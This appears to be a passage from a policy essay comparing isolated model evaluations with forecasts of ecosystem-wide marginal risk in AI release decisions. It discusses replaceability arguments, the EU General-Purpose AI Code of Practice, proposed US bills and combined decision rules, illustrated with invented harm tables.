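Another team can repeat an isolated test on the same model and check the score. The overall effect of a release can't be checked this way, because nobody can run the same year twice, with and without the release. An isolated test also makes responsibility clearer, because a developer that releases a model after it fails can't blame a hospital for patching its software slowly. The developer can't pass the test by pointing to a rival's dangerous model either, so a series of small increases in risk can't take the whole industry past the limit unnoticed. The test result is still correct even if forecasts of other people's behaviour are badly wrong.

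These advantages are smaller in practice. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Knowing who is responsible for a test result also doesn't settle who is responsible for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think people believe safety is a property of the model partly because it would be convenient if it were, since a company would then be liable only if its safety guarantee failed. As a start, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

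The claim that isolated tests fail less badly is the most doubtful. A decision based only on such a test also relies on a forecast that nobody will respond. In the invented cyberattack example, harm before the release is $50 million, and suppose a rule blocks any model that adds more than $20 million. Model A raises the success rate only from 5 to 6 percent, but it is so cheap that attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Model B is the model from the original example, with strong defence.

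| Model | Added harm if nobody responds | Added harm after responses | Decision from the isolated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$10m | +$40m | Approve |
| B | +$30m | −$8m | Block |

The test measures both models correctly and leads to the wrong decision both times.

Wrongly blocking a model is often easier to correct than wrongly releasing it. A developer can release a withheld model a month later, with defenders going without it in the meantime, but can never recall open weights. This is a good reason to distrust optimistic forecasts about an open-weight release. It does not justify the isolated test for model A, because that test made the optimistic assumption that attackers would not change their behaviour.

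### What the decision-maker controls

Even with a perfect forecast, an assessor has to compare the release with an alternative, and the right alternative depends on who is deciding. Suppose five companies are about to release equivalent models, and three of the companies are in one country. If at least one model is released today, the harm over the year will be $60 million, no matter how many others are released. The two companies outside that country will wait four months if the three inside it don't release.

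| Who holds back | What comes out anyway | Harm prevented this year |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Four equivalent models today | $0 |
| The three companies in one country | Two foreign models after four months | $20m |
| All five | None of the five | $60m |

The claim "others would do it anyway" is true for a single company, true only after a delay for the country, and false for the five companies together. A national regulator that accepted it from each of its three companies would approve all three and allow $20 million of harm it could have prevented. The regulator should instead compare what happens if a rule binds everyone it governs with what happens if there is no rule.

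A regulator can also overestimate its control. It can't stop foreign releases or take back models that people have already downloaded. Given the similar Chinese releases, an American rule against gpt-oss might have delayed the harm only briefly. But a country's rule may lead other governments to adopt one, which a single company's restraint is less likely to do.

### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

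A company may be wrong to release a system even if it correctly predicts what its rivals would do. Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), imagined George, a chemist who badly needs work and opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory offers him a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would do the research with more enthusiasm. Utilitarian reasoning favours accepting. Williams objected that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what the other man would do as for his own actions, and treats his deepest commitments as one more preference to weigh.

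William MacAskill took the other side in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He defends taking a well-paid job in a morally controversial industry to give much of the money to charity. Part of his defence is that someone else would otherwise do the job and cause similar harm without making the donations.

A careful AI company that says a careless one would take its place makes much the same argument that George hears. The argument is weaker for the company, because it depends on a replacement being both likely and similar. If there is a 90 percent chance that an equal model would appear anyway, and the harm is $100 million, the release still adds $10 million of harm on average. A company's release can also change what its rivals do, whereas one chemist's choice of job probably has little influence on other chemists. Williams's objection doesn't fully apply to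 a company either, since it concerns a person's integrity and it isn't obvious that a company has any. It applies more directly to an engineer whom the company asks to build the model.

Replaceability affects how much harm a company can prevent by holding back a system, so it would be odd to ignore it when deciding whether to release. It has much less to do with who should pay for the harm afterwards, as in the asbestos mines example. A law could therefore let a developer use replaceability as an argument when it applies for permission to release, but not as a defence when a victim sues.

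### What the EU asks for

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. Under its safety chapter, a developer has to define tiers of risk in terms of the model's capabilities, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The chapter is therefore mainly a rule about absolute risk, and tests of the model are central to it.

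The Code treats other people's behaviour as supporting information. Developers have to gather information that doesn't depend on the model, for example by studying what other models on the market can do. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the offense-defense balance and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Since the safety margin has to allow for changes in the sources of risk, a developer arguably has to allow for more attackers after a release. But the Code doesn't state this explicitly or require a forecast of how each group will respond.

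The Code also lets developers do less for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk.
- No other known difference would materially raise the risk.

A developer that meets these conditions can, for instance, skip the usual independent outside evaluation. This resembles a marginal-risk test, but a dangerous rival can't serve as the reference. The reference model must either have gone through the full process and been found acceptable or have been on the market before the Code was published. There must also be no other reason to think its risk unacceptable. The developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which usually rules out a competitor's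 closed model. If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

One exemption does use purely marginal reasoning. A developer doesn't have to follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The Commission has been able to enforce the obligations behind the Code since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover, and have a model withdrawn or recalled (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November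 the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its safeguards after a rival's release, but a developer that follows the Code would still have to show that the risk from its own model is acceptable.

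### The bills in Congress

The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Status on 4 December | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent organisations check models, with no binding federal safety standards |
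| MONITOR Act | New bill | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet government standards |

All three would mainly assess the model, but part of the SAFE AI Act addresses how developers respond to one another, by letting the government limit how fast companies' capabilities grow. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, and a limit on every American company would prevent that within the United States. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. However, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, at least two and a half times the lag AISI measured between closed and open-weight models in cybersecurity.

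People disagree as much about who should set the standards as about what the standards should measure. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that the government, not AI companies, should set binding standards, and that independent audits should be mandatory. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

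### Rules that combine the two

A decision rule can use both kinds of assessment. A third example, model C, helps compare some possible rules. Model C would give many people serious help in making a pandemic pathogen, but a rival is about to release an equivalent model, so the forecast of harm added by releasing C would be near zero.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test only | Approve | Block | Block |
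| Ecosystem forecast only | Block | Approve | Approve |
| Isolated test, and a forecast can only block | Block | Block | Block |
| Absolute limit on catastrophic risk, and forecasts decide below it | Block | Approve | Block |

The last rule stops the harmful model A, allows the protective model B, and prevents a developer from using its rival to justify model C. But the table assumes that the forecasts for A and B are right. If defenders respond only modestly to model B, it adds $27 million of harm instead of removing $8 million, and the last rule will have approved it. The rule that uses forecasts only to block releases would have avoided that mistake, but it also blocks every release whose benefit depends on defenders.

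Staged access lets a developer avoid choosing in advance. The developer of model B could give it to defenders first and open it to everyone only after they have fixed enough flaws. The decision then depends more on a count of repairs, which outsiders can check, than on a forecast. If Anthropic had required maintainers to fix half of the serious open-source flaws it had reported, Mythos Preview would have failed that condition in May 2026, when they had patched 14 percent of them. A condition like this needs an end date or a review, because a rival's release could make further waiting pointless.

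An absolute limit has a drawback for model C. If the rival goes ahead, the developer's restraint may prevent very little, and vaccine researchers lose a useful tool. Even so, the developer should not be the one to make an exception, because it would profit from the exception and can't stop its rival. A regulator could consider the exception and also act against the rival, at least if both companies are in its jurisdiction.

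The developer also must not be able to change the limit. The EU Code lets each developer define its own tiers and justify them to the AI Office, so a developer could define them leniently enough to release model C. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the standard.
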